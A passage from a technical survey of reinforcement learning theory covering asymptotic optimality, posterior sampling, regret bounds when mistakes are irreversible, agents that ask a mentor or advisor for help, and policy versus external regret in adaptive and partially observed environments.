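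In this example, an agent can avoid the problem by testing the lever at random, with a probability that shrinks slowly enough that the tests never end. The gap is an average over the agent's future coin flips, so it shrinks along with that probability. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) left open whether randomised policies could achieve the strong form in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that they can in all computable environments, provided the effective horizon stays bounded. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

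Another approach adds exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. BayesExp, by Lattimore and Hutter, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the information it could expect to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it spends a whole effective horizon gathering as much information as it can, then returns to that policy. Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. They also point out that its exploration is wasteful because it learns about every part of the environment, including parts it already knows to be unrewarding.

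### Why posterior sampling gets there

Posterior sampling explores only where some plausible environment offers reward. Leike and colleagues study a version that redraws an environment after each ε-effective horizon, with ε shrinking over time. They prove that if the prior gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, the expected gap tends to 0 in each of them, whatever the discount function. This property, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, still allows the agent to make bad mistakes infinitely often, as long as their probability tends to 0.

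The proof in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* relies on the agent's repeated draws. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment μ converges to a positive number, so the agent keeps drawing μ from time to time. It also keeps drawing any other environment ρ that retains weight. Each draw tests the forecasts for the drawn environment's optimal policy over a full horizon. If ρ kept making wrong forecasts for either policy, it would lose its weight. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for the two optimal policies, and leaving out the history, we therefore eventually have

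V(π_ρ, μ) ≈ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≥ V(π_μ, ρ) ≈ V(π_μ, μ)

The inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. So even when the agent draws the wrong environment, its policy does nearly as well in the true environment as the best policy does.

For the levers with a 5% prior, posterior sampling with a horizon of 90 steps tries the uncertain lever in one draw out of twenty on average. If the lever is good, the agent finds out after about 1,700 steps on average and loses nothing after that. But at γ = 0.95, rewards that late hardly count at the start. If a drawn policy runs for its full 90 steps even when the first pull fails, posterior sampling has an expected discounted reward of about 0.573, compared with 0.6 for never trying. Never trying is therefore better under the prior, even though an agent that never tries stays wrong for ever if the lever is good.

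Posterior sampling doesn't attain the strong form of asymptotic optimality, because once it starts to explore, it must continue for a whole horizon and loses a fixed amount. It can also miss information that a Bayes-optimal agent would give up reward to get. Leike and colleagues cite a bandit in which the most efficient way to learn is to take actions already known to be inferior. Posterior sampling rarely takes such actions, because they are optimal in very few of the environments it might draw.

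### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

Unlike the gap, regret also includes past losses. To bound it, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is *recoverable*. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one, and another follows the optimal policy throughout. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected discounted rewards from step t onwards tends to 0 as t grows.

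They prove that in such an environment any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including posterior sampling, has sublinear regret. The proof requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent could spend a constant fraction of its time exploring.

Exponential discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy because the effective horizon never grows. In the lasting version of the earlier two-state example, state 2 is better but takes time to reach. At γ = 0.95, the best continuation is worth about 0.66 from state 1 and 1 from state 2. An agent still in state 1 is therefore about 0.34 behind one in state 2, however late it switches, so the environment is not recoverable even though it is weakly communicating.

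As the horizon grows, the ten steps the agent needs on average to reach state 2 matter less and less. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which give an effective horizon (at ε = 0.01) of about 110 steps at t = 100 and about 9,200 at t = 1,000,000. With such weights, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly.

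The regret theorem gives no rate, unlike the bounds for Markov decision processes. Leike and colleagues concede that an optimal agent in their sense can be "arbitrarily lazy", because its performance over any finite initial period doesn't count. The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the worse of two levers only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret, but under exponential discounting its gap is at least some fixed positive size at each of these steps.

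### A broad guarantee or a good prior

In a 2018 discussion of Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of AI alignment, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor disagreed about which kind of optimality to aim for. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's later overview, says the programme's overall spirit has stayed similar. Kosoy wanted agents with regret guarantees across a broad class of environments. No agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments, so she looked for an assumption about the world that would make one possible. One candidate was that an agent can explore the world in layers, learning enough in each to avoid the traps in the next. Her guarantees apply as the discount factor γ approaches 1, rather than as time grows, because an agent that only has to do well eventually may give up most of its discounted reward.

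Taylor preferred an agent like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of doing well in every environment of a broad class. Her and Kosoy's main test case was a version of the two locking doors, with one button that leads to heaven and another that leads to hell. Kosoy pointed out that a learnable class cannot contain both the environment where the first button leads to heaven and the one where the second does. Taylor saw no reason to exclude either and would rather give up asymptotic optimality. She also objected to how posterior sampling handles unlikely but dangerous hypotheses. If an agent using it gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it samples. Kosoy expected the agent to have discarded such a hypothesis before it could act on it.

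For learnable classes, Bayes-optimal policies meet the regret guarantee as γ approaches 1, so the two aims are compatible. For other classes, each side has a theorem that supports it. Dogmatic priors show that a prior can be broad and still be unsafe to rely on. Kosoy made a similar point with an agent that never lifts its left arm because it suspects this would send it to hell. The button example supports Taylor's view, because no guarantee covers both versions and only a prior can provide a reason to choose one button over the other.

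Kosoy also doubted that planning under a prior could explain why intelligence works so well in the actual world. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior, and she thought its success in this particular world should not be a coincidence. Taylor answered that evolution selects the priors that work from among many. But she agreed that we need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe, and that Bayesian reasoning alone does not explain it.

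## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

With the two locking doors, no policy has a useful guarantee. Let the good room be on the left in environment α and on the right in environment β, and let the first reward already come from the room the agent has entered. A policy that goes left with probability p has an expected discounted reward of p in α and 1 − p in β. Someone who knew the environment would get 1 in either, so the policy's two regrets add up to

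R(π, α) + R(π, β) = (1 − p) + p = 1

At least one of the regrets is therefore ½ or more. Their sum doesn't depend on the discount factor, so greater patience doesn't help. More memory or computing power doesn't help either, because the first action determines every later reward. The agent achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret, ½, by choosing its first action with a fair coin toss.

A planner with a prior still has a best policy. If α has probability 0.4 and β has probability 0.6, Bayesian regret is

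0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.2p

The Bayes-optimal policy is to go right, with a Bayesian regret of 0.4. No policy can improve on this, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by making the irreversible choice. The first reward identifies the environment exactly, but by then the agent can no longer use the knowledge. In the two-lever example, a failed test lost 0.6 but left nine pulls in which to use the result.

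### Ways to recover a guarantee

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work by how it gets around this problem. The table applies each approach to the two doors.

| Approach | Effect with the two doors | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Assume there are no traps | Excludes the problem | No guarantee where mistakes are permanent |
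| Reset the agent | One wrong choice costs one episode | Somebody must be able to undo the mistake |
| Forgive past errors | Behind the wrong door, the agent has nothing more to lose | Low regret is compatible with almost no reward |
| Build in knowledge of what is safe | The agent knows which door to take | Somebody must have this knowledge and write it down |
| Let the agent ask for help | A helper chooses the door | The helper must be available and trustworthy |

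Assumptions that exclude traps vary in strength. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) lists four classes of Markov decision process, each containing the one before: ergodic, unichain, weakly communicating and multichain. The multichain class is the general one and includes the example of the two doors. Plaut and colleagues argue that the narrower classes poorly model high-stakes decisions, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

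Forgiving past errors means starting the comparator from wherever the agent has ended up, as in γ-regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version for a stream divided into intervals. In each interval, the comparator inherits the agent's behaviour up to that point and then acts optimally. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

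Kosoy concludes that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, but doesn't consider this a strong assumption. For any task that people can already do, somebody has the knowledge. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Training in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, works only if the simulator reproduces everything that matters about the real task, such as performing surgery or operating a spacecraft. Kosoy therefore prefers to have a person in the loop.

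### Exploring until something breaks

An agent can also be asymptotically optimal despite past errors. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that meeting even this standard is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the true environment satisfies a certain condition, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

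An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it lost the means to destroy itself.

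The condition, called the *No Heaven assumption*, is that the agent's expected discounted reward in the true environment does not approach 1. It rules out only near-maximal rewards over most of the agent's effective horizon, so individual rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often.

The proof uses environments that the agent cannot rule out. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times, although it keeps getting the opportunity to try it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh try and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a continuation worth 1 for one worth less by some fixed amount, so it is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely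 often, including plans that might destroy it. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it, the probability of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.00005.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality, where the dangerous situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps. Their conclusions also hold for posterior sampling, BayesExp, and the strongly asymptotically optimal agent from 2019, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

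The theorem does not estimate how long the agent lasts. It also does not distinguish a harmless loss of access from a crippling one. An agent that dismantled the only bomb within reach would fit its conclusion as well as an agent locked in a padded cell. The theorem covers agents that must do well in every computable environment, so it does not apply if a designer can justify excluding the environments where one more try leads to paradise.

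A Bayes-optimal agent also avoids it, because it can stop exploring, as it does with the levers. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given their theorem.

An agent called Mentee leaves its exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the actions, more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to 0. The proof requires a bounded effective horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's actual policy.

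Alternatively, the mentor could veto dangerous actions as the agent proposes them. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But in a complex environment, a mentor may never take some disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. Mentee's guarantee covers environments far more general than Markov decision processes, but it holds only in the limit and doesn't bound the reward lost while the agent learns.

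### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy bounds that loss for a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment, one of which is true. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor, whose action it then observes. The hypotheses share finite sets of states and actions and known rewards. Each specifies the transition probabilities and the advisor's policy.

Call an action *safe* in a state if taking it does not reduce the highest long-run reward the agent can still expect. The advisor is *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

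- It takes only safe actions.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

These conditions don't require a good advisor. In a bandit every action is safe, so an advisor that chooses between the steady and the uncertain lever by flipping a coin is ε-sane for any ε below ½. An agent that always delegated to it would lose an average of 0.2 per step if the uncertain lever is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The agent therefore has to work out for itself which of the actions it has learned are safe is the best.

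Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check. It initially gives all N hypotheses equal probability and divides the stream into intervals of m steps.

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and looks up that hypothesis's optimal policy.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would take this action with positive probability under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
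3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's action.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this eliminates the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

In the two-door problem, a sane advisor always goes left in α and right in β. Suppose the agent draws α and wants to go left. The advisor would never go left in β, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes the correct door for the true environment, and the agent has no regret after a single delegation.

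The number of delegations stays small because each one is informative. When the agent delegates because its preferred action may be unsafe, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε under at least one remaining hypothesis and never takes it under at least one other. The agent assigns each of these hypotheses a probability of at least η, so watching the advisor yields information of at least order ηε on average. With N hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is at most log N, which limits the expected number of delegations to order log N / (ηε).

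Without the threshold η, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating almost indefinitely. Discarding such hypotheses allows calculated risks, but the agent may discard the true one. The probability of this is at most about ηN. Up to a constant, and with A for the number of actions, Bayesian regret is at most

ηN + t/m + √((1 − γ)m log N / η) + (1 − γ)m log N · (1/ε + A) / η²

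The first term is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The term t/m is the loss from changing plans every m steps. Here t measures how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, and it plays much the same role as the span. The square-root term is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last term is the loss during intervals in which the agent delegates.

A smaller η reduces the risk of discarding the true hypothesis but makes the agent delegate more. With longer intervals, the agent changes plans less often but acts on each wrong guess for longer. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is then of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability. Ignoring constants, an agent that expects to last 10,000 steps has a normalised regret of 0.1 and delegates 10 times. An agent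 that expects to last 100 million steps has a normalised regret of 0.01 and delegates 100 times.

The omitted factor can be enormous. For the regret under each single hypothesis, it is

(N⁶ · log N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4)

With 100 hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, this is about 5,250. Even if the remaining constant is 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only when the agent's expected lifetime is about 8 × 10¹⁴ steps. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses falls below it at about 8 million steps. The bound for a single hypothesis is larger because it divides the average bound by the prior weight 1/N.

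The finite list of hypotheses is learnable when the agent can delegate. By the theorem about learnable classes, the Bayes-optimal policies for the enlarged problem therefore learn it too. A Bayes-optimal agent with access to a sane advisor consults the advisor often enough that its regret vanishes as γ approaches 1, without any built-in safety check.

### A mentor when no state comes twice

Kosoy's algorithm needs an explicit list of hypotheses, and updating beliefs over a realistic list would take far too much computation. Plaut and colleagues use no prior and allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent never observes rewards, but before acting it can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state.

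Regret over T steps is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the agent gets trapped in one that gives 0, the agent's regret is about T. Because regret is measured against the mentor rather than the best policy for a known environment, an agent with a mediocre mentor may have low regret and still earn little.

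To know when to ask, the agent has to judge whether a situation is familiar. Plaut and colleagues represent each state as a point in n-dimensional space and assume *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. If π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then using π(s′) in state s instead may change the probabilities of the next state by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment. If the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm, the numerical representation has to place the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold.

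They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. With two actions, they measure simplicity by the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of states on which the class contains every possible pattern of choices. For policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold", d is 1. The states must also be spread out enough that no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. This last condition is unnecessary if the class is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

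At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action, then finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that action. If this state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor what to do, takes that action, and stores it with the current state. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks the mentor at random times to train the predictor. A wrong prediction can do little harm, because the agent acts on it only near a state where the mentor took the same action.

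With a distance threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), both regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on L, d, σ and the extent of the state space. The calculation is easiest to follow with one dimension and a million steps. The threshold is then 0.001, and the agent asks about 32,000 random questions, which is enough to limit the predictor to about 32 mistakes. Each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001, for a total of 0.032. In the worst case, such a change costs the agent all its reward for the rest of the stream, so regret is at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000, or 3.2% of the largest possible loss.

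The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n grows, because the agent has to ask about every region of the state space and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Over a million steps, the same calculation gives 10% for two dimensions and 53% for ten. Reaching 10% in ten dimensions would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinitely many states when every mistake is recoverable, so irreversibility does not seem to be the cause.

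Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor if the advisor avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues only show that their agent approaches its mentor's performance, but their agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has. It also has to observe the full state, and one of its steps takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks its mentor.

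### One policy for each horizon

Kosoy's bound and the bound from Plaut and colleagues each concern a family of policies. The designer first fixes the discount factor or the number of steps, then sets the thresholds to match. Fixing these in advance is often only a convenience when there are no traps, but when choices are irreversible, it can determine whether vanishing regret is possible at all, even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

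Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes, receiving nothing, and then stop permanently. If it stops after k steps, it receives 1 − 1/k at every later step, so stopping then is worth γᵏ(1 − 1/k). The best choice is to wait 10 steps at γ = 0.99, for a value of about 0.81, and 100 steps at γ = 0.9999, for about 0.98. The informed optimum approaches 1 as γ does, and a family of policies that waits about 1/√(1 − γ) steps has negligible regret.

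No single policy can match this for every γ. If a policy waits 10 steps, its value approaches 0.9, so its regret approaches 0.1. If it chooses the waiting time at random, its regret approaches the average of 1/k over the times k at which it might stop. This average is positive because the policy has to stop at some finite time to earn anything. If it never stops, its regret approaches 1.

The same difficulty arises with calculated risks. Suppose one fixed policy has a probability q of ever entering a trap that ends all future reward, while a better-informed agent would have avoided the trap and earned 1 per step. Over a long enough stream of T steps, the policy's regret is at least about qT, however small q is. Becoming more careful later does not help, because the policy has already taken the early risk. A family of policies can lower q as the horizon grows. If q is T^(−1/4), the expected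 loss from traps is of order T^(3/4), which is sublinear. Kosoy's threshold η lowers q with the horizon, and Kosoy notes that the algorithm is therefore not *anytime*, meaning it has to be adjusted to the target discount factor.

Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks would remove the need to know T. These tricks run the algorithm for a planned number of steps, then repeatedly restart it, doubling the planned number each time. They work well for ordinary sublinear regret, where the latest block dominates the total. But the proof for irreversible environments requires the total damage to tend to 0 as T grows, and a restart cannot remove damage from earlier blocks. In one dimension, ignoring logarithms, the damage bounds for all the blocks add up to about six times the bound for the first. The designer can make this total small by starting with a long block, but that total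 stays fixed as the stream continues, so the resulting regret bound grows in proportion to T.

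## Which comparison is right when the world reacts to past actions?

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor that faces the situations its own actions lead to. Many other regret bounds, like γ-regret, add up what some other action would have earned in the situations the agent actually reached, even if an agent that always took that action would never have reached them. The two methods agree when earlier actions don't affect later rewards, but can disagree completely when they do.

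### External regret and policy regret

Suppose an opponent sets the rewards for T steps. The reward at step t is rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), so it may depend on every action the player has taken. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) lets the opponent fix all these functions before the first step. This doesn't weaken the opponent, because each function can specify a different reward for every possible sequence of actions. The player sees only the reward it receives. The comparator is the best constant action.

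*External regret* is

External(T) = max over a of E Σ [ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

and *policy regret* is

Policy(T) = max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − E Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

with both sums over t from 1 to T. In external regret, the comparator takes action a at step t but inherits the player's earlier actions. In policy regret, it has taken a from the start. The regret R(π, μ) used so far also gives the comparator its own history, so it is a form of policy regret with a much wider choice of comparators.

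For an extreme case, suppose the player has two actions, left and right, and starts with left with probability p. The opponent gives a reward of 1 at the first step regardless of the action. At every later step, it gives 1 if the first action was right and 0 if it was left. External regret is zero because, with earlier actions held fixed, changing the current action doesn't change the reward at that step. But a player that always went right would receive a total reward of T, while this player's expected total is T − p(T − 1). Its policy regret is therefore p(T − 1), or about 500 when p = 1/2 and T = 1000.

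This is the problem of the two locking doors, with an opponent in place of the lock. Arora and colleagues use it to prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The opponent picks the action that the player is most likely to take in the first round, and if the player takes it, punishes them in every later round. With k actions, the player takes that action first with probability at least 1/k, so the policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/k.

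They also point out that a player can lower its external regret by reducing the comparator's reward. If the opponent always responds to some action by giving no reward at the next step, a player that keeps taking this action gets almost no reward. Every comparator that inherits the player's history also gets almost none, so external regret stays bounded although the player has learned nothing useful.

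### Opponents with a limited memory

The impossibility result requires an opponent with unbounded memory. If the reward depends only on the current action and the m before it, Arora and colleagues can convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret. The new algorithm divides the stream into blocks of τ steps, repeats one action within each block, and gives the original algorithm the block's average reward as if it came from a single step.

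After the first m steps of a block, the opponent remembers only the repeated action, so the reward is what a player that had always taken this action would get. Only those first m steps can distort the comparison. If the original algorithm's external regret over J steps is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the distortion but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm with R(J) = √(7Jk log k), a suitable block length gives a bound of about (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With two actions, a million steps and m = 1, the blocks are 47 steps long and the bound is about 43,000, or 4.3% of the largest possible loss. With m = 10, the bound is about 23% of the largest possible loss.

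Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better rate was possible. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that it isn't, apart from logarithmic factors. The opponent in the proof remembers only one step and adds one unit of loss each time the player changes action, which is enough to force regret of order T^(2/3). If the player also sees the losses of the actions not taken, a switching penalty forces regret of only order √T. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that other opponents with bounded memory can still force T^(2/3) when the player has this information.

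*Online Decision Making with History-Average Dependent Costs* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2023) shows how long a memory the player can cope with when rewards depend on the average of the last m decisions. Its example is a media outlet whose audience judges it by its reputation. If the audience remembers everything, sublinear regret is impossible. Suppose no subject attracts viewers in the first half of the stream, and a coin toss then decides whether sport or finance will attract them in the second. On average, half of the outlet's early programmes were on the wrong subject, and these still make up a quarter of its record at the end. The outlet therefore loses about 0.17T compared with one that covered the right subject throughout.

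If the number of programmes the audience remembers, m, grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, Hebbar and Langbort's algorithm has regret of order √(mT). Over a million steps, this is about 10,000 when the audience remembers 100 programmes and 100,000 when it remembers 10,000. The result requires that the outlet learn after each step what every subject would have earned, and that its decisions affect the payoffs only through the average.

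### When the two measures conflict

Low policy regret doesn't imply low external regret. Suppose the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. In each round, the player earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if only the player defects, and 0 if only the opponent defects.

| Player's moves | Reward per step | External regret per step | Policy regret per step |
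|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

No sequence of moves keeps both external regret and policy regret sublinear. With the opponent's move held fixed, defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so every act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the external regret against constant defection. A player with sublinear external regret must therefore defect nearly all the time and forgo the rewards of cooperation. But a run of n defections followed by a return to cooperation earns 0.4n − 0.2 less than cooperating throughout, a loss of at least 0.2 per defection. Keeping policy regret sublinear therefore requires cooperating nearly all the time, which makes external regret grow by about 0.4 per step.

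*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states that such incompatible cases exist and gives a different example. The player's reward is 0 if its previous two actions differ. If they match, the reward is ½ for playing the same action again and 1 for switching. As described, the example doesn't quite prove the claim, because a player that repeats the cycle left, left, right, right has no external regret and averages ½, the same as any constant action.

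They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use *stable* algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m moves hardly changes its probabilities of choosing each action. EXP3 is stable, but copying the other player's last move is not. Policy regret here compares the player with one that switches to a constant action for the last m steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, two stable learners both end up defecting, although lasting cooperation could have earned each of them three times as much. Neither has much policy regret, because a few steps of cooperation would not have changed the other's behaviour.

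### Comparators that need a memory

In all these examples the comparator repeats one action. In many problems, even someone who knows the environment needs the history to act well, because the latest observation doesn't reveal the state. The standard model is the *partially observed Markov decision process*. The agent receives an observation o with a probability q(o | s) that depends on the hidden state s, and has to keep a belief b about which state it is in. After action a and observation o, the belief becomes

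b′(s′) = q(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N, summed over s

where N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the transition probabilities P and acts on their belief about the hidden state. Earlier work by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used the best policy that depends only on the latest observation. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues consider that comparator too weak, because the algorithm that does well against it has linear regret against the belief-based policy.

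Without knowing P, the agent can't calculate the comparator's belief about the hidden state. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues use posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a candidate for P and computes its own belief as if that candidate were true until the next draw. The agent can't count its visits to hidden states, so it uses expected counts to decide when to redraw.

For a finite set of candidates whose optimal values have a span of at most H, they prove a regret bound of H log T plus a constant. With H = 10 and a million steps, the first term is about 138. But the theorem assumes that, after every history, any two candidates' predictions of the next observation differ by at least a fixed amount. The agent then learns which candidate is true whatever it does, so it never has to give up reward to explore. The two-lever example violates this assumption, because pulling the steady lever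 gives no information about the uncertain one. For infinitely many candidates, they bound the Bayesian regret at order T^(2/3), under two technical assumptions. In both cases the agent must already know the observation probabilities q.

Some such assumptions are necessary. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) prove in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* that regret in episodic problems must in general grow exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, if only one sequence of 20 binary moves opens a combination lock and nothing happens until the last move, the agent has about a million sequences to try. When the observations are informative enough about the hidden state, their regret bound is polynomial in the episode length.

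In a *restless bandit*, each lever has a state that keeps changing whether or not the agent pulls it, and the agent sees only the state of the lever it pulls. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a device choosing between two radio channels, each either busy or free. If each channel is free half the time and changes only rarely, staying with one channel succeeds half the time. Staying on a channel while it is free and switching when it is busy succeeds about three quarters of the time, because it fails for long only when both are busy. An agent with no regret against the best single channel could still earn about a quarter of a unit less reward per step than this simple policy with a memory.

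Ortner and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the best policy for someone who knows how every lever behaves but, like the agent, sees only the lever being pulled. Even this policy sometimes has to explore, because knowing a lever's probabilities doesn't reveal its current state. If a lever was recently in a bad state, pulling it may have a lower expected reward than pulling a steady alternative, but it shows whether the state has improved.

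The relevant history is the last observed state of each lever and the number of steps since that observation. Ortner and colleagues use this history as the state in an adaptation of UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, and obtain regret of order √T. Their bound also contains a factor of 4D for every lever, where D is the lever's diameter. For ten levers of diameter 2, these factors multiply to about a billion. The lower bound is only √(ST), where S is the total number of lever states, and they suspect that the dependence on the diameters may come from the proof. They also show that no policy that calculates a separate index for each lever is optimal in every restless problem, whereas by Gittins's theorem such a policy is optimal for levers that change only when pulled.

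The best policy is also hard to find, even for someone who knows every probability. Jung, Abeille and Tewari (2019), in *Thompson Sampling in Non-Episodic Restless Bandits*, note that it may not exist without further assumptions, and that computing it is generally intractable when it does. They let the designer choose a *policy mapping*, which assigns a policy to each possible set of lever probabilities, and they measure regret against the policy assigned to the true probabilities. The mapping can use the Whittle index policy, for example, which is an efficient approximation to the optimum for restless levers. They prove that posterior sampling with such a mapping has a Bayesian regret of order √T log T if the mapping's policies meet a condition similar to a bounded span. Using a mapping makes the problem computable, but low regret then only means that the learner performs nearly as well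 as the policy the designer picked, which may not be optimal.

An agent may also not know how much history to remember. In *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013), the agent has a finite list of ways to summarise its history as a state, such as the last observation or the last two. At least one summary turns the problem into a Markov decision process, but the agent doesn't know which. The comparator is the optimal policy for that process. This setting suits a single stream without resets, where the agent has to compare the summaries while its rewards already count.

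*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for this problem. Maillard and colleagues announced an improvement to √T, but their proof relied on an earlier one that turned out to contain a mistake. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, proves the √T rate for a simpler algorithm. It calculates an optimistic forecast of average reward for each summary, follows the policy with the highest forecast, and discards a summary if the rewards fall too far short. It doesn't need to identify the correct summary, because a wrong one does no harm as long as its rewards match the forecast. If all summaries have the same number of states, the rate is UCRL2's multiplied by the square root of the number of summaries. With four summaries, the earlier figure of 224,000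 for ten states and five actions doubles to about 447,000.

### Deviation regret

These comparators all require some structure in the environment. Bowling and Elelimy, in a fuller 2025 version of their paper written with Szepesvári and White, propose a measure that can be used without any. Their agent has a *learning rule* σ, which selects from the history one of a fixed set of simpler policies to use next. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to whatever policy the rule selects. It might change the action in one state, for example, or replace every selection with the same fixed policy. *Deviation regret* is

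Dev(φ) = (1/T) · Σ { E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] }, summed over t from 1 to T

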